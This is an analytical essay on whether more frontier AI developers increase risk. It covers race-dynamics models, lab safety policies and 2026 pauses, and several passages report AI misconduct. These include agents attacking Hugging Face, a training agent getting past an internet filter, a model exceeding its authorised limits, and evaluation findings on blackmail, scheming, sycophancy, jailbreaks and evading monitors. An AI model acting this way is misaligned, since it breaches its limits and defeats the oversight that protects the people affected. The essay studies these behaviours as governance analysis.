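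The first column of risks below is calculated from Polborn's formula for the safest equilibrium, assuming that the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe and that risk rises steadily as limits loosen. The contest is also assumed to be very sensitive, so that limits 1 per cent looser than a rival's raise a firm's odds of beating that rival by about a third.

| Firms | Risk from Polborn's formula | Risk if no firm can gain from a larger jump either |
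|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 42% |
| 3 | 39% | 40% |
| 5 | 32% | 38% |
| 10 | 21% | 34% |

The formula overstates the benefit of a crowded field because it is based only on whether a firm would gain from small changes. In a field of ten, a firm that loosened its limits by 10 per cent would raise its chance of winning from 10 to 66 per cent, which outweighs the added danger. When the calculation also accounts for larger changes like this one, extra firms still help in this example, but much less.

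The result also depends on firms settling on the safest equilibrium. Every firm choosing the loosest possible limits is also always an equilibrium, and it is the only one if the contest is sensitive enough. Ten firms would probably find it harder than two to settle on the safest one.

Even in the model most favourable to entry, a new firm can raise the risk sharply, because the firm that values the prize most sets the standard for the others. When the contest is less sensitive, two firms that value the prize at a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe face a risk of 6.7 per cent. Adding a third firm like them lowers the risk to 6.1 per cent, but adding one that values the prize three times as much raises it to 15.4 per cent.

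### Two firms that fear being second

Other economists study races between exactly two players. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) considers two players that must each decide when to deploy AGI, where the first to succeed takes nearly everything. Each player faces the same risk of catastrophe whether it deploys or waits, because if it waits, its rival will deploy instead. The harm from a catastrophe therefore cancels out when a player compares its options, and only the prize affects its choice.

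Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy even though deploying has a negative expected value. A worse catastrophe makes this region larger because it lowers the value of deploying without weakening the incentive to go first. Tan proposes eliminating the region by making developers privately liable for the harm or making the winner share the prize.

The cancellation depends on a rival that will deploy anyway, and just as dangerously. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a failure exceeds the advantage of going first. A third player would probably strengthen Tan's effect by making it more likely that somebody will deploy regardless of what the others do.

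Competition can also make firms too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a system now or test it privately and decide later. A firm that releases first wins a larger share of the market, which can cause a race to the bottom. But if the two systems are alike, one firm's release also shows the other whether its own system is safe. Each may then wait for the other to go first, even when both would earn more by releasing together.

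Choi and colleagues find that a race to the bottom is more likely in this model when the firms' systems are similar and so share weaknesses. A firm gains most from going first when both systems turn out to be safe, because only then does it have a rival to take customers from. Similar systems are more likely to both be safe, so similarity gives each firm more reason to rush, even though it can also limit the number of separate failures.

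Firms in this model can withdraw an unsafe system after one period, so the possibility of learning from a rival's release is more relevant to serious but recoverable harm than to an irreversible catastrophe.

### When two firms pace themselves

In Tan's two-firm model a worse catastrophe doesn't deter anyone, but in Fudenberg and Koh's (2026) *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which also models two firms, greater danger makes restraint easier. Each firm can change its speed at any moment and respond to the other. Safety improves at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety work can handle. Above that level, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can avoid this risk by pacing, or advancing only as fast as safety does.

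If the risk of disaster per unit of time is constant once the leader is above the safe level, the outcome depends on three numbers: α, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits; β, the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them; and g, the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed.

If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), and they race when the risk is below this amount. If its rival will race regardless, a firm gains (1 − g)α by racing rather than pacing. When the risk is above that amount, a firm in the lead does better to slow down for a while even if its rival does not, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

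With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Between them, both firms would rather pace, but each should race if it expects the other to, so the outcome depends on what they expect of each other. Faster safety progress, higher risk and more patient firms all favour pacing.

Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that hides its internal models until release can build up a lead before its rival finds out. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who follow unreleased models could shorten it. Their version with hidden models assumes that a system poses no danger before release, but the 2026 security incidents happened during pre-release testing.

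The disagreement with Tan comes from what a firm expects its rival to do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that waits removes the danger at least until the follower catches up, and the follower may then pace as well. In Tan's model, each player expects the other to deploy regardless of its own choice.

It isn't obvious how these results extend to more than two firms. Fudenberg and Koh's comparison can be repeated for more firms by assuming that every rival reduces a firm's profits at the same rate. With α at 2, β at 0.5 and g at 0.5, the risk needed to sustain pacing then falls from 0.75 with two firms to 0.25 with four. A race among four firms destroys more profit than a race between two, so the threat of a race is a stronger deterrent. Adding firms therefore need not, by itself, make pacing harder.

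Trust is a bigger obstacle. If each rival independently has a 10 per cent chance of being a firm that will never slow down, the chance that a firm has at least one such rival is 10 per cent with one rival and 34 per cent with four. One such rival may be enough to end pacing, since any departure from it can set off a general race.

Under the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader waits while the follower catches up, and the two then share the market. If new followers kept arriving, the leading firms would have to share it with more and more rivals and would gain less from waiting.

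### What stays the same when a firm joins

| Model | What a newcomer leaves unchanged | Effect on the firms' behaviour | Effect on total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The industry's total resources | More spending on speed, less on safety | Rises |
| Gan, main version | Each laboratory's computing, and the industry's danger at a given speed | Faster, up to a ceiling | Rises |
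| Gan, danger fixed for each laboratory | Each laboratory's computing and danger | Slightly slower beyond three | Rises in the cases he computed |
| Polborn | The danger at a given level of restraint | More careful beyond two firms | Falls beyond two firms |
| Tan; Choi and colleagues; Fudenberg and Koh | The number of firms is always two | Not modelled | Not modelled |

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model applies to a newcomer that hires staff from existing laboratories and outbids them for chips, while Gan's applies to one whose investors pay for computing capacity that nobody would otherwise have built. Since the supply of chips is fixed only in the short run, the same newcomer could take capacity from its rivals at first and add to the total supply later.

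Whether a new firm adds a separate danger of its own matters even more, because the only model in which extra firms help assumes that it doesn't. That assumption fits the danger from a mistaken belief that every developer shares, such as trust in a flawed training method, but not accidents or thefts, because a newcomer has its own staff who can make mistakes and its own model weights that can be stolen. Gan's version, which gives each laboratory a fixed danger, fits those cases better, and in it total risk rises even when each laboratory slows down.

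## How laboratories have behaved under pressure from rivals

Most of the race models predict that a laboratory takes fewer precautions when rivals are close behind. Anthropic's and OpenAI's written policies partly fit this prediction, because both companies have made some precautions depend on what other developers do. Their conduct in the second half of 2026 fits it less well. Both stopped work that their rivals were free to continue, though only after their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

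### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, in September 2023. The company originally committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. The third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced that commitment with ones that depend on what competitors do.

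Anthropic's most important commitment applies when it has built, or will soon build, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It must then have a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It "will delay AI development and deployment as needed" to get one, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Under another commitment, if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic will match their precautions and delay its own models until it has done so.

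Neither commitment applies when a careless competitor is close behind, the situation that most worries people about racing. More developers make that situation more likely. If each competitor independently has an 80 per cent chance of giving Anthropic good evidence that it is careful, the chance that all of them do is 64 per cent with two competitors and 33 per cent with five. A significant lead is also harder to keep over five competitors than over two.

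Both commitments also apply only to extremely capable models, which Anthropic's working definition describes as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of a lower threshold for automating AI research, though it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that the model had reached it (Anthropic's history of the policy, 2026).

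Anthropic's explanation closely resembles the race models. It argued that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

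Pressure from rivals was only one reason Anthropic changed its safety rules. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that under the old rules a model that reached a higher threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic therefore had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one. That incentive would exist without any rivals, though rivals make a pause more expensive.

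The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee who pushed for the change points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The employee also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in cases its commitments don't cover. This leaves Anthropic free to be careful, but a competitor deciding whether to slow down can't rely on Anthropic to do so.

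OpenAI had adopted a similar clause in 2025, in the Preparedness Framework that serves as its own safety policy. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, if a competitor at the frontier "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to:

1. confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed;
2. acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
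3. judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
4. keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's.

OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met these conditions. The third is easier to meet than it looks because, once a competitor has released a dangerous system, a second one with slightly better safeguards adds little to the overall risk, just as a second open-weight release adds little after the first. Any developer can trigger the clause, so each new developer gives OpenAI another possible reason to relax its rules.

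A company may never use a clause that permits weaker safeguards. Anthropic, however, did give up a commitment and named its competitors as the main reason. This is the clearest documented case of competition lowering a safety standard. Companies also loosen their rules for other reasons. In May 2025 Anthropic exempted attacks by sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards, explaining that such insiders did not significantly affect the risks the standard was meant to address.

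### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused for two weeks some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepared its latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

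New precautions may have delayed OpenAI more than the pause did. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company's new monitoring uses about 20 per cent of computing. If this applied to all of OpenAI's computing, and its capacity doubled every nine months like the industry's, the monitoring would set the company back by between two and three months. That is longer than OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in September, which was less than two months. OpenAI therefore gave up a substantial amount of computing with a rival close behind, which the simplest race models would not predict.

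But it didn't hold back for long. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later.

Anthropic disclosed in its 31 August post on alignment and security that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks during the same summer. The two companies' pauses overlapped, but each followed incidents involving the company's own models, so there is no sign that one was copying the other.

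OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter that should have kept it off the internet and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

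On 28 September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, confirmed that the company had held the model back and explained what had changed:

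- OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access.
- Teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training systems, to test whether containment works.
- It monitors every internal use of a frontier model that involves tools.

OpenAI acknowledged that its new requirements slow the pace of releases. Before the end of the year it nevertheless released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

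Meta also delayed a model's launch. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported in mid-September that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited both safety and security as reasons. He presented the delay as evidence that companies could make such decisions themselves, so the industry didn't need to slow down together.

Rivals did not visibly follow OpenAI's September pause. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, though with restricted access at first. These companies had probably planned their launches before OpenAI paused, so the dates don't show that they sped up to exploit the pause. A few weeks is too short to test Gan's result that rivals slow down somewhat when one laboratory shows restraint.

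OpenAI seems to have stayed among the leaders despite the pauses, since its models remained close to the top of the Intelligence Index that autumn. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported in early September that the company had an unreleased model more powerful than Astra, which had produced a proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems. A company with a stronger model in reserve can shelve a release more easily than a newcomer with only one model.

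### Calls to slow down together

By September, senior people at both OpenAI and Anthropic were saying publicly that the race was going too fast. Axios reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thought no laboratory had made enough progress on safety to continue scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", a view he published three days after GPT-6 Astra came out. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, but also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

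On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need for pacing and pledged to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right".

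OpenAI therefore matched the one measure that each company can take without slowing down. This is a modest success for competition over safety, because Anthropic's offer put pressure on OpenAI to make the same one. Coordinating the pace of development would require a greater sacrifice and the agreement of Meta, whose chief executive saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown. But the evaluators might make coordination easier later by quickly revealing when a company breaks an agreed slowdown, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest, provided that companies let rivals see the findings.

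On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Gan expects it to have no effect on the speed of the race. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and cannot be legally enforced, and all six companies are American. It therefore places no obligation on a Chinese developer a few months behind or an American company that joins the frontier later.

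Explaining the American government's objection to a pause, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported. This argument assumes that racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes that assumption with a model of two sides. Let W be the value of winning, D the harm from losing control of AI, and q the chance that the winner loses control. If both sides pause, each gets zero. A side that races while the other pauses gets (1 − q)W − qD on average, which is negative when q is above W/(W + D). If D is nine times W, the threshold is 10 per cent.

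Above the threshold, each side would rather pause if it is sure that the other will too, but would still race if it expected the other to race. Bessent's objection then becomes a problem of trust and verification. The threshold depends on how much a government or company values winning, and people with the most to gain may have a much higher threshold than the public.

Companies' lobbying gives some reason to doubt how much they want binding rules. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, criticised OpenAI for trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September. It may prefer one national rule to many state ones, or it may favour national regulation because it doesn't exist yet.

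### The race to the top

Competition could also raise safety if rivals copy the safest company or if customers, staff or governments reward it. People often call this a race to the top.

Companies have copied one another's safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, its first such policy, credited other organisations for publishing responsible scaling policies and encouraged the rest of the industry to adopt similar approaches. Anthropic has said it hoped to set an example for other companies' policies. In its 2026 policy, it also promises to try to match any competitor that introduces a significantly better precaution, if that precaution is practical for Anthropic too, although it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

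Copying continued in the autumn of 2026. On 29 October OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, around five values, including honesty and minimising harm. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that this echoes the "constitution" Anthropic uses to guide its models. OpenAI admitted that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version.

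Each additional developer is another chance for someone to introduce a precaution that the others could adopt, but weaker rules can spread in the same way. OpenAI adopted its clause on careless rivals in 2025, and Anthropic made its own commitments depend on what rivals do the following year. No evidence shows that Anthropic copied OpenAI, but each company's policy now partly depends on the other's conduct. If one lowers its standards, the other can use that to justify doing the same.

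Customers may also pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to run chatbots. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice damages the agency's reputation or earns it a fine, so both the agencies and the provider can gain from spending on safety. The agencies spend more than would maximise their combined profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the others. Business stealing therefore encourages safety in this model, rather than speed as in Gan's.

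Each business's incentive to spend on safety can still shrink as competitors join, even as it grows relative to the industry's interest. In Tsoy's equations, suppose the products are moderately similar, costs are half the highest price a customer would pay, and the provider charges no fee. With two businesses, a small cut in accident costs is worth 1.3 times as much to a business if it alone makes the cut as if both do. With five, the ratio is 2.3. But each of the five sells less, so the cut adds about a third less to its profit than it would with two.

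The developer of the AI model may still spend too little on safety, because it doesn't capture all the benefit. Tsoy finds that minimum standards raise safety, but that strict ones can reduce profits enough to slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. His analysis covers only small, frequent errors and explicitly excludes catastrophes. Customers can punish a company for a rude chatbot but may never get the chance to do so after a disaster. He also studies competition among businesses that use AI, so his main results don't show how another frontier developer would affect safety.

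### Races in the laboratory

Experiments, unlike history, can hold the technology fixed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* paired people online and asked each to run a company in a race. In each round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them 1.4 points more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

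Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that people's general attitude to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. The results on competition come from analyses the researchers chose afterwards, so they are weaker evidence.

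The clearest result is that players responded to their opponents. In one version of the analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, a player who was further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048) in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just played Unsafe, the estimates suggest instead that those further ahead were somewhat more likely to repeat it.

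The setback in this game harms only the player who suffers it, whereas real developers pass much of the danger on to everyone else, so the game may understate how far competition encourages risk. It may also overstate it, because the players were strangers competing for a couple of pounds, with no regulators, customers or colleagues to answer to. Every race had exactly two players, so the experiment can't show what effect a third would have.

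In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game and added races with three, four and five players. In the first five rounds of the two-player version, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 per cent of the time and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 per cent, the lowest and highest rates among the models. People chose it 56 per cent of the time. The 180 larger races, with 6,120 decisions in total, used copies of two small OpenAI models.

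| Players | Unsafe choices, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices, GPT-5.4-nano | Points per round for each player if all choose Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% | 0 |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% | −0.2 |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as players joined. Pham and colleagues do not attribute these figures to group size, because the rewards also changed. The last column, calculated from their payoff rule, shows that when all players choose Safe, a group of five loses points every round, while a group of three gains them. The instructions also became longer, and there was no matching two-player race.

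The wording of the instructions mattered far more than the number of players. Describing a company's executive to a model as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The models may not have followed the game well either. In a separate check, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Choices made by such models are poor evidence of what company executives would do.

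### Why the record can't isolate the number of developers

Nobody has been able to compare the same AI technology with two developers and with six. The group of leading developers has changed since 2023, but over the same period models have become far more capable, governments have begun to regulate them, and companies have found failures they had not seen before. Even Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 has at least two explanations. The company blamed competition, but its models were also approaching thresholds at which the old rules would have become burdensome.

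A better test would need a developer to enter or leave suddenly for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a funding collapse in its parent company. Researchers could then compare the other developers' safety spending before and after, but companies seldom publish those figures. OpenAI's estimate for monitoring is an exception, though it covers only one type of precaution.

Most of the 2026 pauses followed an incident, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after bad test results. These decisions are therefore better evidence of how laboratories respond to their own failures than of how they respond to rivals. An incident brings lawsuits and political attention, so a company may pause to protect itself even if it would never have slowed down for safety alone. OpenAI's two-week training pause in August was equivalent to about half a point of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, too little for outsiders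 to detect any reaction by competitors.

Companies also choose what to disclose, and they have good reason to announce a pause but little reason to reveal that they skipped a test to keep up with a rival. The public record therefore probably includes more of their restraint than of their corner-cutting. OpenAI, for example, admitted to gaps in its monitoring only after the Hugging Face attack.

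## Whether rivals act as backups and as checks on each other

An extra developer might lower total risk even if competition makes everyone hurry. It can act as a backup by taking over the work of a developer that fails, and as a check by finding problems that another developer has missed or hidden. A backup helps only when one developer's success is enough. Many dangers are avoided only if no developer fails, and an extra developer increases the risk from those.

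### One success or no failures

Suppose three independent developers each fail 10 per cent of the time. All three fail together 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001), and at least one fails 27 per cent of the time. Having three developers instead of one therefore makes disaster 100 times less likely if any working developer can prevent it, but nearly three times as likely if any single failure can cause it.

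In engineering, redundancy means having spare units that can take over when one fails. A passenger jet with two engines can fly on one, so the second engine protects it against a loss of power. But the second engine could also catch fire, and thrust from the first wouldn't help put the fire out.

| Developers | All fail | At least one fails | All fail, if half the risk is shared | At least one fails, if half the risk is shared |
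|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% | 5.3% | 15% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% | 5.0% | 19% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 34% | 5.0% | 23% |

If each developer independently has a 10% chance of failing, adding a second lowers the chance that all fail by 9 percentage points and raises the chance that at least one fails by the same amount. Adding a third lowers the chance that all fail by only 0.9 points, but raises the chance that at least one fails by 8.1 points. Most of the value of backups therefore comes from the second developer, while the chance of at least one failure keeps growing.

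A developer may be much more likely to stop work than to cause a catastrophe. If each developer has a 10 per cent chance of stopping and a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, adding a third lowers the chance that all of them stop by 0.9 percentage points and raises the chance of a catastrophe by about 1 point. Adding the third developer still does more harm than good if a catastrophe is far worse than an interruption.

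In the last two columns, half of each developer's risk comes from a common-cause failure. This cuts the chance that at least one of three developers fails from 27 to 19 per cent. But it also makes the failure of all three about 50 times as likely, so the developers provide much less backup for one another.

### What a rival can replace

Useful services can continue as long as one developer keeps running. During OpenAI's pause in September 2026, for example, customers could turn to Anthropic's and Google's new models. A government may find it easier to order a developer to stop if hospitals and banks can switch to another. But the developer that stops may lose those customers for good, which gives it a reason to resist. And a pause meant to keep a dangerous capability out of use fails if another developer offers that capability, so every developer has to hold back.

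Alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, also seems to need only one success, provided the other developers adopt the method that works. Suppose three laboratories try different methods, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of working. There is a 66 per cent chance that at least one works, and if the other laboratories then adopt it, all three are safe. If each laboratory keeps its own method, the chance that all three are safe is only 2.7 per cent.

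Rivals can act as backups only if a laboratory with a working safety method publishes it, and the others recognise that it works and have time to switch. Recognising a working method may be the hardest part, because a flawed one can look sound until a system is capable enough to get around it. A single large laboratory could also try several methods, although its managers might drop the less fashionable ones.

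Models with different flaws could also monitor each other. If one monitoring model misses 20 per cent of harmful actions and a second independently misses 20 per cent, only 4 per cent get past both. If the second instead misses half of what the first misses, 10 per cent get past both.

Models from different developers share many of the same flaws. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) ran the same kinds of test on six models, four from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. All except OpenAI's o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In the worst cases the models, including o3, encouraged simulated users who seemed delusional. For all six models, an automated auditor mainly found prompts that got the model to help with misuse.

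The rates differed, though, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with harmful requests more readily than the other models. These results show that two companies' models share kinds of flaw, but not how often they fail on the same case, which is what matters when one model monitors another. A newcomer that trains its model on a leader's answers probably inherits some of the leader's mistakes, so it would make a poor backup for that leader.

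### Many AIs against one

OpenAI's founders made the best-known argument for having many developers when they started the organisation in 2015. According to an account quoted in Greenspun's *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (2023), they concluded that many competing systems would act as checks on each other. Musk thought the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. The founders explained their reasoning in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, part of which is reprinted in Afflictor's *We Want AI To Be Widespread*. Altman compared AI systems to people, most of whom are good and can together contain the few who aren't. He thought that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors" (quoted in Elektor).

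The argument holds only if most AI systems are well behaved, the good ones are strong enough together to stop a bad one, and defence is about as easy as attack. It also compares many systems with a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else. Many systems may well be safer than that, but this is weak evidence about whether six similar developers are safer than three.

Where attack is easier than defence, having a majority of good systems may not be enough protection. If good AI systems guard 100 important targets and stop 99 per cent of attacks on each, a rogue system that attacks every target once has a 63 per cent chance of breaching at least one. Cybersecurity is partly like this, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. Forethought makes a related point about theft, which matters more the more AI favours attackers.

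Having more rivals also helps little against a system that is far ahead. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004), an article on guarding nuclear sites, notes that a force that copes well with three attackers may be hopeless against ten. AI developers were only months apart in 2026, so a rival's systems might have been strong enough to resist a rogue one. But in the race-to-the-precipice model, the same closeness makes the leader cut its precautions, so a field whose developers are close enough to restrain rogue systems may also be more likely to produce them.

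The founders' comparison with people is weakest where it assumes that AI systems misbehave one at a time. Copies of one model share its faults, and about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A million copies of one developer's model therefore offer much less protection than a million independent systems would. This is a reason to want several developers, if their models have different faults. Hugging Face used another developer's model, GLM-5.2, in its defence, which is the closest real case to what the founders had in mind. But it is only one case, and the attackers had already got in.

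### When more guards mean less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States rushed to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could increase the very risks it was supposed to reduce. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists Sagan's three reasons:

- **Common-mode error.** One fault can defeat several guards at once. For example, each new guard might be secretly working with the attackers.
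- **Social shirking.** Each guard makes less effort because others are there to do the job.
- **Overcompensation.** People who feel better protected take more risks.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system as guards were added, and the results supported two of the three.

Bunn showed how much the argument about shirking depends on the numbers chosen. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried three other assumptions. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

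| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% per added guard | Each loses 5% per added guard | Each starts at 10% and improves by a fifth per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |

In Sagan's version, security is best with two guards and collapses at six. If each added guard instead reduces every guard's current effectiveness by 15 per cent, security levels off at about 92 per cent with four or five guards and then slowly declines. Bunn finds this more plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't think a sixth guard makes the whole force ineffective. In the last column, guards are weak alone and become more effective as others join, as might happen if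 a small force expected to lose and planned to run.

Sagan's three reasons apply to AI developers only by analogy. A developer might test less thoroughly because it expects rivals, customers or governments to catch what it misses. It might also release a riskier model because it trusts other companies' defences. But nobody has measured either effect, so we don't know which column AI resembles.

Bunn's practical points may apply better to AI. He worried that hiring guards quickly would lower standards because many sites were competing for the same recruits, and he cited interviews suggesting that this had happened at some American nuclear plants. New AI developers also compete for a limited number of experienced safety researchers, which may leave every laboratory with fewer of them.

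However, a larger force can follow rules that a small one can't. People who handle nuclear weapons work under a two-person rule, so that no one is alone with the means to cause a catastrophe. A sole developer would have no rival of similar skill to act as the second person, although an outside evaluator might fill that role.

### What two rivals found when they tested each other

The best-documented case of rivals checking each other is from June and early July 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. They published the results on 27 August.

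Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, alongside its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Its main tool was an AI agent that played users and invented situations for the model under test. The agent started from 250 scenario descriptions and held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. A version of Claude then scored the behaviour, usually without being told whose model it was judging. Other tests used hand-built scenarios, such as one in which a model could use blackmail, or measured whether a model could do a harmful task unnoticed by a monitor.

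Bowman and colleagues found no model from either company "egregiously misaligned". They judged o3 and o4-mini to be overall at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more worrying. They gave detailed help with requests such as planning terrorist attacks when their instructions encouraged it, and a simple direct request was usually enough.

OpenAI (2025) compared the two Claude models with four of its own. Claude was best at following its developer's instructions when a user's requests conflicted with them, but it was easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false answers, Claude refused up to 70 per cent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and gave more false answers. In tests for scheming, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 schemed least.

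Both companies therefore published results that favoured the other's models in some respects, which suggests that they weren't just trying to make each other look bad. How much they learnt is less clear. Anthropic said that OpenAI's results had revealed limitations in its models and that the work had improved its own tools. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on, although some unusual scenarios were new to it. Neither company's summary names a serious danger that the tested models' developer had missed.

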